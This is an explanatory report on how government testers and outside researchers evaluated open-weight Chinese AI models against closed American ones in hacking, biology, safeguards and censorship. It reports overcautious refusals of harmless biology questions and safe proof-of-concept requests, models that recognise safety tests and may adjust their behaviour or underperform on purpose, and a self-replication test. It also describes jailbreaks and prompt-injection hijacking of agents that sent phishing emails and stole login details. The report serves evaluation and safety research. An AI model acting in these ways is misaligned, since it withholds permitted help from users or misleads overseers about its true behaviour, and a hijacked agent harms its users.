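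The main weakness of using a single number is the assumption that a stronger model is more likely to succeed at everything. V4 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, but its rating was 199 points lower because it did worse in hacking, programming and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five subjects, and a different mix would have produced a different gap.

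To express a gap in months, CAISI plots the ratings against release dates and fits a straight line through American models that set a new record at release. It does the same for Chinese models. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

### Writing exploits

ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI scores the model by the percentage of milestones it reaches. The first milestones include reproducing a crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

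UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32% and GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. Other government results on the same benchmark help to put these in context:

| ExploitBench score (%) | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report | Joint Kimi K3 report | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 24 | 21.0 |
| Kimi K3 | not tested | 32 | not tested |
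| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | not stated | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | not stated | not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | not stated | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | not tested | not tested | 52.1 |

Kimi K3's average score is not far below that of Opus 4.8, but it did not reach the last milestone, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 tasks. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 tasks. This difference matters more to an attacker than the average score, because an exploit that only crashes a browser is much less useful than one that takes control of it.

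GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint report six days later, and neither report explains the difference. The scoring method may have changed. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task when it tested GLM-5.3, according to 日本時事新聞. If it had already done this for the joint report but not for its own, the later score would be higher. The Japanese institute's score of 21.0%, from one attempt per task, is consistent with this explanation. But the match could be a coincidence, because the institute used different software and got a lower score than CAISI for Opus 4.8. Different settings or chance could also account for the 2.6-point difference. GLM-5.2 is clearly below Kimi K3 on either figure.

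CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. That is higher than Mythos Preview's 57.2%, but the July report does not mention taking the best of several attempts, so the two figures may not be comparable. The Japanese result is more reliable evidence of progress. With one attempt per task, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the 41 tasks, and GLM-5.2 on none.

The Japanese institute described limits to ExploitBench. The test runs V8 by itself, without the further defences of a real browser. The flaws are also public, so a model may have read about them during training. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can produce working exploits for known flaws, but not that it can find new flaws or take over a fully protected computer.

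### Attacking a simulated network

UK AISI's test "The Last Ones" covers more of an attack. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the two most reliable succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

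UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. One success in ten attempts proves that this is possible, but the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulation is also easier than a real network in some ways. Nobody defends it, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a path to the end exists.

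GLM-5.2's failure is harder to interpret. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. UK AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long task. The distinction matters for an open-weight model because better agent software might fix the second problem without retraining.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

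UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in hacking. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The lower end comes from 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The upper end comes from the simulated networks, which UK AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. UK AISI also checked the short-task result using its full set of 96 tasks and a budget of 50 million tokens, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

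| Open-weight model | Tester | What it measured | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five subjects combined | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
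| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the 32-step network than this table suggests. It performed worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

These figures give the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, not the time an open model will need to match today's best. Closed models made an unusually large jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind by this measure when it came out in June, but Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

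GLM-5.3, released in August, closed much of that distance. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic compared its ability to build complete exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which was about four months older. A more cautious estimate by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. By either figure, defenders have only a few months to prepare after a closed model acquires a dangerous skill.

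### Disputable comparisons

In September 2025, CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. It based this on one American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. In May 2026, it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

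The result depends heavily on the model chosen for comparison. CAISI said it excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a sensible way to find the best American alternative for a customer on a budget. But because it excludes expensive models, it cannot show how much someone would save by switching from one.

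UK AISI compared the models' costs. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. A full attempt at the simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, and someone running the weights themselves would pay for computing power instead. The low prices matter for security because an attacker who fails can afford to try again many times.

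The joint report on Kimi K3 rests on much less evidence than the GLM-5.2 report. Kimi K3's overall hacking rating comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' ratings draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged this, labelled the results preliminary and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. They attributed the small selection of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" but did not describe that setup. The weights were not due to be released until four days later.

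A wider margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the 41 tasks, so Kimi K3 could still be better or worse at kinds of hacking that ExploitBench leaves out. The simulated network helps address this gap because it tests different skills, and the models rank in the same order there as on ExploitBench.

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, presented the first report as a victory. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The report responded to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI also looks for foreign influence. For example, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

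This mandate affects what CAISI studies. All six reports are about Chinese models and use American ones for comparison, so none gives a similar assessment of an American release such as Meta's Muse Spark Open. The measurements look more balanced than Lutnick's statement. CAISI later reported that V4 Pro was good value and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world. Neither finding supports the claim that American AI dominates. UK AISI, which answers to a different government and used its own hacking tasks, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6.

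## How did the government testers measure safeguards?

CAISI tested whether some of the models would refuse harmful requests and whether an attacker could make them act against their users. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models very weak on both counts. R1-0528, an update of R1, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American comparison models answered 8%. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

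In the GLM-5.2 tests, CAISI ran the open-weight models without filters and the American closed models with their filters on.

| Report | Refusals and jailbreaks | Agent hijacking | Political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | No | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Yes | Yes | No |
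| Kimi K3, with UK AISI (July 2026) | Only whether safeguards stopped the hacking tests | No | No |

The CAISI report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only ability and cost, not safeguards. *Security Stress Test* reports that the research organisation FAR.AI attacked the model and found that a public jailbreak for the older V3.2 worked on it unchanged.

### DeepSeek's models

CAISI used "overtly malicious" requests for its jailbreak test, so refusing was clearly the right response. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that under public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware in 95–100% of tests, compared with 5–12% for the American models.

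DeepSeek's own tests support this finding, since most jailbreaks also worked on the original R1 without the company's filter. DeepSeek used different requests and jailbreaks, so CAISI's high figure probably isn't due only to an unlucky or unfair choice of questions. CAISI ran the weights itself, so its 94% figure doesn't apply to DeepSeek's app, where the filter stopped most jailbreaks.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to make an AI agent do something its user did not ask for. NIST had earlier experimented with AgentDojo, an open-source test from researchers at ETH Zurich. The test gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank.

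Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow the attacker's instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulation. A ratio alone does not tell a user how often this happens, since 12 times could mean 12% instead of 1%, or 96% instead of 8%. Press accounts of the full report give some rates for the other two DeepSeek models:

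- R1 tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models, according to Ticong.
- V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

### Thirty malicious requests to GLM-5.2

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with a private set of 30 requests for help with hacking, covering planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and getting past common defences. Much hacking knowledge is also useful to defenders, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

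CAISI first gave each model the requests without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. This is fairer than using the same jailbreak on every model, because a jailbreak that fails on one may work well on another. But the developers could have seen all 30 and trained their models to resist them.

CAISI used an AI grader to judge whether each answer fully complied with the request. It also measured how many relevant keywords each answer contained, using a separate marking scheme for each request. The keyword score matters because a jailbroken model may agree to help and then write something useless.

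GLM-5.2 fully complied with a low percentage of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. Even the most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. Each of the 30 requests changes the result by 3.3 percentage points, so the test can distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, but it cannot reliably rank two models with similar scores.

### Ten exploit-building tasks

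CAISI also ran GLM-5.2 on ten tasks from ExploitBench, the test of writing exploits for known browser flaws. This time it counted how many messages, up to 300, a model completed before the model refused to continue or a safeguard blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

CAISI's explanation is that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the request isn't openly malicious. In ExploitBench, the model has to write a working exploit, which security researchers also do as part of their normal work. If CAISI is right, an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak and can give the model the technical task without saying how they plan to use the result.

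However, the two tests differ in format as well as wording. Each of the 30 requests called for a single answer, whereas ExploitBench is a long task in which the model uses tools, so GLM-5.2 might refuse less because it is working as an agent. An outside test makes this less likely. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, GLM-5.2 fully refused 71.6% of 194 openly malicious agent requests and Kimi K3 refused 69.6%. CAISI could check more directly by adding a malicious purpose to the same ten exploit tasks.

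Ten tasks is also a small sample. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks on average would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of these ten.

Kimi K3 behaved similarly in the joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The joint report has no refusal rate for openly malicious requests. It also has no comparison with American safeguards, because the testers had again switched off the closed models' filters.

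Allowing exploit work can be reasonable, since defenders need it to find out how serious a flaw is. But once people have downloaded the weights, Z.ai and Moonshot can't limit exploit work to customers they have checked.

### Biology questions

CAISI's biology test is a private set of sensitive questions, again asked with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. It answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. As with hacking, jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

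The test measures whether a model answers and how much relevant detail it gives. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong answer could score as high as a right one. The result is therefore evidence of how readily GLM-5.2 answers, not of whether it can answer correctly. Readers also can't see which questions CAISI considered sensitive, or judge how many of them a biologist might have good reason to ask.

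### Hijacking GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 did best on agent hijacking. In CAISI's private test, HijackEval, an agent works with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and CAISI hides attacks among them. CAISI paired four malicious tasks with three hiding places, for 12 combinations.

For each combination, CAISI picked whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against the model on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success rate on a different set. Separate sets matter because the best attack on the first set may owe part of its success to luck. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

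A perfect score against known attacks does not show that a model can resist new ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was much less common.

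CAISI also used automated red teaming, in which software searches for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of attacks than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. The test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs, so CAISI was right to conclude only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

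This resistance to hidden instructions is more useful in an open-weight model than a high refusal rate. Someone who wants help with a crime has a reason to strip out refusals, but a company that runs GLM-5.2 as an office assistant wants it to ignore hidden instructions and has no reason to remove that protection. An attacker usually can't change the company's copy, but can download the same weights and practise on them for as long as they like without the developer noticing.

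### Political censorship

Two of the reports include a test of whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. For the DeepSeek report, CAISI asked the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

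NIST reports that Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested, but barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since its DeepSeek report, so these scores can't be compared directly with the ones in that report.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the censorship it found must come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service. That is useful to a news organisation or a school that plans to run the model. But the censorship test doesn't measure whether a model will help with an attack, because a model could repeat every party talking point and still refuse every request for malware, or do the opposite.

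### Filters on one side only

For the GLM-5.2 safeguard tests, CAISI used the versions of Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 that the public can use, including any classifiers for particular subjects. It ran GLM-5.2, a DeepSeek V4 model and Kimi K2.6 without adding any filters, as someone would get them by downloading the weights. This leaves two possible comparisons untested:

| | Without system-level safeguards | With system-level safeguards |
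|---|---|---|
| American closed models | No safeguard results | Tested |
| Chinese open-weight models | Tested | No safeguard results |

The comparison is realistic for an attacker who can either sign up for a commercial American service or run GLM-5.2 privately. It is less realistic for a company that uses GLM-5.2 through a hosting service with its own filters. CAISI warns that tests of such services could give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

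It also cannot show whether Z.ai did a worse job than Anthropic or OpenAI of training its model to refuse, because the difference might come mostly from the American companies' filters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which recorded blocked requests separately from the models' own refusals, found that the services it tested blocked most biology requests before the model wrote anything. Such blocking may explain some of the American models' good results on CAISI's biology questions.

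In DeepSeek's tests, the company's filter cut R1's rate of unsafe answers to jailbreaks by 81.6 percentage points. The gap between R1-0528 and the American models in CAISI's 2025 test was 86 points. If CAISI also tested the closed models with their filters running that year, filters could account for much of the gap, though the two tests used different requests.

CAISI could have separated the two effects by giving the same 30 hacking requests to the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 it used to measure ability, which had no system-level safeguards. It could also have run GLM-5.2 with a published filter such as Qwen3Guard to measure how much protection a careful host can add.

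In a related objection to the 2025 report, Hartford, who makes models with few or no refusals, argues in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, which also tend to have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. The objection is only partly fair, because one of the four American models in the report was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. But CAISI's summary gives a single figure of 8% for the American models, so we can't tell from it how gpt-oss did by itself. The objection applies better to the GLM-5.2 report, where all the American models in the safeguard tests were closed.

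### No altered versions

CAISI says it did not test any version of GLM-5.2 whose safeguards someone had "removed or abliterated". This omission matters most for the 30 malicious requests and the biology questions, where an altered copy might answer most of what the original refused. CAISI describes its safeguard results as "a lower bound" on how easily someone could misuse the model, because they cover only misuse "through prompting alone".

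## What did outside researchers find in the models as released?

Outside researchers found that open-weight models refuse dangerous requests much less often than the most heavily safeguarded closed models. In a large test using hazardous biology questions, the best open-weight model refused 47% and the worst 6%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96%. Open-weight models did better on openly malicious requests but almost never refused technical hacking tasks. In June 2026, a Singapore laboratory reported that Chinese models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes some good results harder to trust.

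### BioTIER's three risk areas

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, built a benchmark that measures both too little refusal and too much. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe its 542 questions, which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. They fall into three areas:

- **Catastrophe Avoidance (249 questions):** the narrow set of highest-risk subjects, such as obtaining dangerous pathogens. Models should refuse these for everyone, and developers should remove the material from training data.
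- **Biomedical dual-use research of concern (149 questions):** methods that scientists use legitimately but that an attacker could misuse. Models should refuse the general public and answer verified researchers.
- **Related Biology (144 questions):** harmless biology, including questions that come close to a dangerous subject without being dangerous. Models should always answer.

The middle policy doesn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't verify who is using a downloaded copy. The developer has to choose between releasing a model that refuses researchers and one that answers everyone.

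SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers between April and July 2026. It asked each question ten times, in a single message without tools or jailbreaks. Requests blocked by the service counted as refusals. Otherwise, three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. An answer with warnings still counted as an answer, but a vague reply that avoided the substance counted as a refusal. The three graders agreed on about 96% of the answers they judged.

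| Model (first run) | Weights | Hazardous questions refused (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4 | 76.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 80.2 | 95–98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 67.2 | About 98–100 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1 | About 98–100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 45.5 | About 98–100 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4 | About 98–100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Under 30 | 95–98 |
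| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Under 30 | About 98–100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | Under 30 | About 98–100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6 | About 98–100 |

Kimi K2.5 answered most of the hazardous questions, yet refused between three and seven of the 144 harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was too cautious, refusing almost a quarter of the harmless questions, mostly those near the boundary with hazardous ones.

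The hazardous score combines the first two areas, so a model that answered every dual-use question and refused every Catastrophe Avoidance one would score 62.6%. A score of 67% is therefore less alarming than it looks. But GLM-5.2 must have answered at least 46% of the questions in the most dangerous area, and DeepSeek-V3.1 at least 91%, even if all their refusals were in that area.

### Why closed models scored higher

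Publishing the weights does not by itself make a model refuse less. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b refused 47.1% of the hazardous questions, and its closed GPT-5 mini, released the same month, refused 46.9%. Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9–12%. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, far less than the larger Claude models, because Anthropic concentrates its strongest protections on its most capable models.

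Some of the advantage of closed models comes from the software around them. SecureBio repeated the test on four closed models in July. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. In Gemini's first run, when none of the refusals came from the API itself, the model alone scored slightly below gpt-oss-120b. In July, almost all of Gemini's refusals came from the API. Google could add a safeguard within weeks to a model already in use, which developers of open-weight models cannot do.

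SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. Results from Marshall and colleagues give this some support. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions in at least four of ten attempts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. An attacker who wants an answer of any kind would therefore gain little by trying several models.

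Like CAISI's biology test, BioTIER does not check whether the answers are correct, so a low score may overstate the danger. SecureBio's argument is stronger for newer models such as Kimi K3, which did about as well as Meta's first Muse Spark on Meta's tests of biological knowledge.

BioTIER also leaves out jailbreaks, longer conversations and languages other than English. SecureBio does not publish the full set of questions, but outsiders can apply for access. It kept some questions back to detect models trained on the rest. Several AI companies helped pay for the work, though Marshall and colleagues state that no funder influenced the questions or saw the paper before submission.

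Other developers have begun to use the benchmark. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the model Beam with a dozen open ones, including Muse Glimmer, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Three of the compared models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, also served as graders, so each graded its own answers. The graders' scores may differ from SecureBio's even for identical answers.

### Refusals of hacking tasks

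The difference between open and closed models was even wider for hacking requests. *CyberDualEval* (2026) gave each of ten models the same 1,290 requests, once each, to analyse software flaws, write a proof of concept that demonstrates a flaw, or write an exploit.

Five of the seven closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five requests, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten and GLM-5.3 refused none.

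The strict refusals had a downside for defenders. At one of its risk thresholds, the benchmark classifies 587 requests as safe, and 157 of these ask for a lower-risk proof of concept. The five strict models refused all 157, more than a quarter of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra came closest to a simple policy of answering every request for analysis and refusing everything else.

Part of the difference could come from the software that ran the models. The closed models ran in their developers' coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, while the open-weight models ran in a general-purpose agent. A developer's tool may add instructions or checks that a general-purpose agent lacks. These additions seem unlikely to explain a difference between refusing everything and refusing nothing, but running all ten models in the same agent would have shown whether they did.

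The non-profit SaferAI got a similar result for GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report, the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. It was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, in line with the government estimates. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. Outsiders can measure an open-weight model's abilities more easily than a closed model's, unless the closed model's developer switches off its filters for them, as American developers did for CAISI.

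The security company Irregular focused on what GLM-5.2 could do. It ran the weights itself on three sets of tests: short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks, and open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on the short tasks, where it wrote custom exploits and changed its approach after a first attempt failed. UK AISI had also found GLM-5.2 stronger on short tasks than on long simulated attacks.

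### Does the wording of a request explain the differences?

Refusal rates for the GLM models range from zero to more than 70%, depending on the test. Most of the spread follows from how plainly the request reveals a harmful purpose:

| Test | Requests | GLM model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 194 openly malicious agent requests | GLM-5.2 | 71.6% refused fully |
| CAISI | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | GLM-5.2 | Full compliance with only a low percentage |
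| Marshall and colleagues | 398 hazardous biology questions, many without an obvious harmful purpose | GLM-5.2 | 33.4% |
| CAISI | 10 exploit-writing tasks | GLM-5.2 | None |
| SaferAI | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks | GLM-5.2 | None |
| *CyberDualEval* | Analysis, proofs of concept and exploits | GLM-5.3 | None |

BioTIER varies the tone and wording of its questions so that a model cannot pass by reacting to alarming words. Some questions are casual, and others read like a scientist's request for help with an experiment. A model trained mainly to notice bad intentions would do poorly on such questions, so CAISI's explanation for GLM-5.2's help with exploits may also apply to biology.

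The choice of questions probably also explains why two tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro conflict. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused every direct harmful request in several dangerous fields, but that almost all of these refusals failed under attack. In BioTIER, V4 Pro refused fewer than 30% of the hazardous questions without any attack. FAR.AI used DeepSeek's own API, so a filter on that service might have blocked some of the direct requests, but the difference in questions is the simpler explanation. A developer who read only the figure for direct requests would think the model much safer than it is.

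In biology, outside and government tests rank the models in the same order. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models it tested but fewer than the other Chinese ones. BioTIER likewise ranks GLM-5.2 above Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and well below the leading closed models. The two testers wrote their questions separately and graded the answers differently, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of either test.

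Hosting is harder to rule out as a cause of differences, because few studies test the same weights with and without a developer's filter. Agarwal (2026) tried this in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*. One set-up ran Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service with its filter on, and the other ran the official weights on another company's servers without a filter. But the first also had reasoning switched on and the second had it off, so any difference between them could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host.

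### Shanghai AI Laboratory's thresholds

Most of the tests above compare models with one another. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, compares Chinese and American models with fixed thresholds instead. It wrote the underlying framework with Concordia AI. A "yellow line" is an early warning and a "red line" marks a risk that nobody should accept. The lines create three zones:

- **Green:** routine deployment, with continued monitoring
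- **Yellow:** stronger safeguards and controlled deployment
- **Red:** suspension of development or deployment

Shanghai AI Lab published the first results in July 2025, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It assessed seven areas and found no model in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line in hacking or in AI research without human control. Most models were green for self-replication and strategic deception, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion, and for most models the lab could not rule out a yellow rating in biology and chemistry.

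A yellow rating calls for controlled deployment, but a developer gives up that control by publishing the model's weights. If the framework is applied consistently, a developer should hesitate to release a model openly once it crosses the yellow line, rather than waiting for the red one.

For version 1.5, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American. Seven had open weights, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, a Qwen3 model and Google's Gemma 3. Gemma was the only American model among the seven, and the selection included no DeepSeek, Llama or gpt-oss models.

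Liu and colleagues updated five of the seven areas. They tested hacking with security puzzles and 32 simulated environments, 17 of them new. The models quickly solved low- and medium-difficulty puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complicated reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). When a first attempt failed, the models rarely found the error or changed their approach.

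This fits the early government findings but is already out of date. The laboratory stopped adding models at the end of January 2026, and in July Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's simulated network attack. Irregular also saw GLM-5.2 recover from failed first attempts.

Liu and colleagues found that newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier generations. They measured this partly by having models try to change other models' opinions, a test that is easy to repeat but may not predict how people would respond. They also tested whether a model would copy itself to other machines when it faced termination. They did not update the biology and chemistry tests, the area where the 2025 ratings were least certain and where BioTIER later found large differences in refusals.

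### Concordia AI's monitoring

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that covers 15 leading developers worldwide. Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, found that only 40% of models scored above 80 on safeguards and 20% scored below 60. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 in all the tests. Honesty was a wider problem, as only four models scored above 80 on the honesty benchmark MASK and 30% scored below 50.

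Concordia AI partnered with Z.ai on the framework by Tse and colleagues, which is a reason for caution about any favourable result for Z.ai's GLM models. The partnership gives less reason to doubt the main finding on safeguards, because the two model families that did best were American and closed.

### Models that recognise a test

In June 2026 Neo Research, a Singapore AI safety evaluation lab, published evidence that Chinese models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The lab used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation.

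The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives detection rates of 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM-5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest, at nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese models' rates had been close to zero a few months earlier.

Accounts of the study differ on what these percentages mean. The Next Web writes that Kimi K2.6 recognised the test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases. A notice for a talk on the findings, *Evaluating AI That Outgrows Our Tests*, mentions only awareness of being tested. A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, as Muse Spark did in most of Meta's evaluations. V4 Pro's written reasoning showed that it considered the scenario fictional, but it did not consistently act on that judgement.

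Test recognition affects the other results in different ways:

- **Deception and honesty:** these tests are the most exposed. A model may behave well because it has noticed an artificial scenario, so a good score from Shanghai AI Laboratory or Concordia AI is weaker evidence than a bad one.
- **Refusals of plain questions:** a single BioTIER question gives a model fewer clues than an elaborate story. If models do recognise these questions as a test and refuse more often as a result, the open-weight models would refuse even less in ordinary use.
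- **Hacking tasks:** recognition could have the opposite effect. A model that takes a task for a harmless exercise may help more readily than it would with a real attack, so GLM-5.3's lack of refusals may partly reflect the test.
- **Capability scores:** these would be too low if a model did badly on purpose.

Researchers usually judge whether a model recognizes that it is being tested by reading its written reasoning, which can mislead them. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio examined 2,544 records of Kimi K3 working on the company's benchmarks and reported that the model constantly referred to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. Kimi K3 may have picked up this habit in training, where software often scores a model's work, so its mentions of a grader may not mean that it can tell a test from a real task.

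A recognition rate of 60% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model mistakes ordinary use for a test. If Kimi K2.6 did so just as often, there would be no particular reason to expect it to behave better in tests than with real users.

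## Who tested versions altered by fine-tuning or refusal removal?

OpenAI tested copies of gpt-oss that it had trained for dangerous tasks before it published the weights. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Meta, Moonshot and Z.ai released newer models between August and November 2026, and their published accounts of these models do not describe such a test either.

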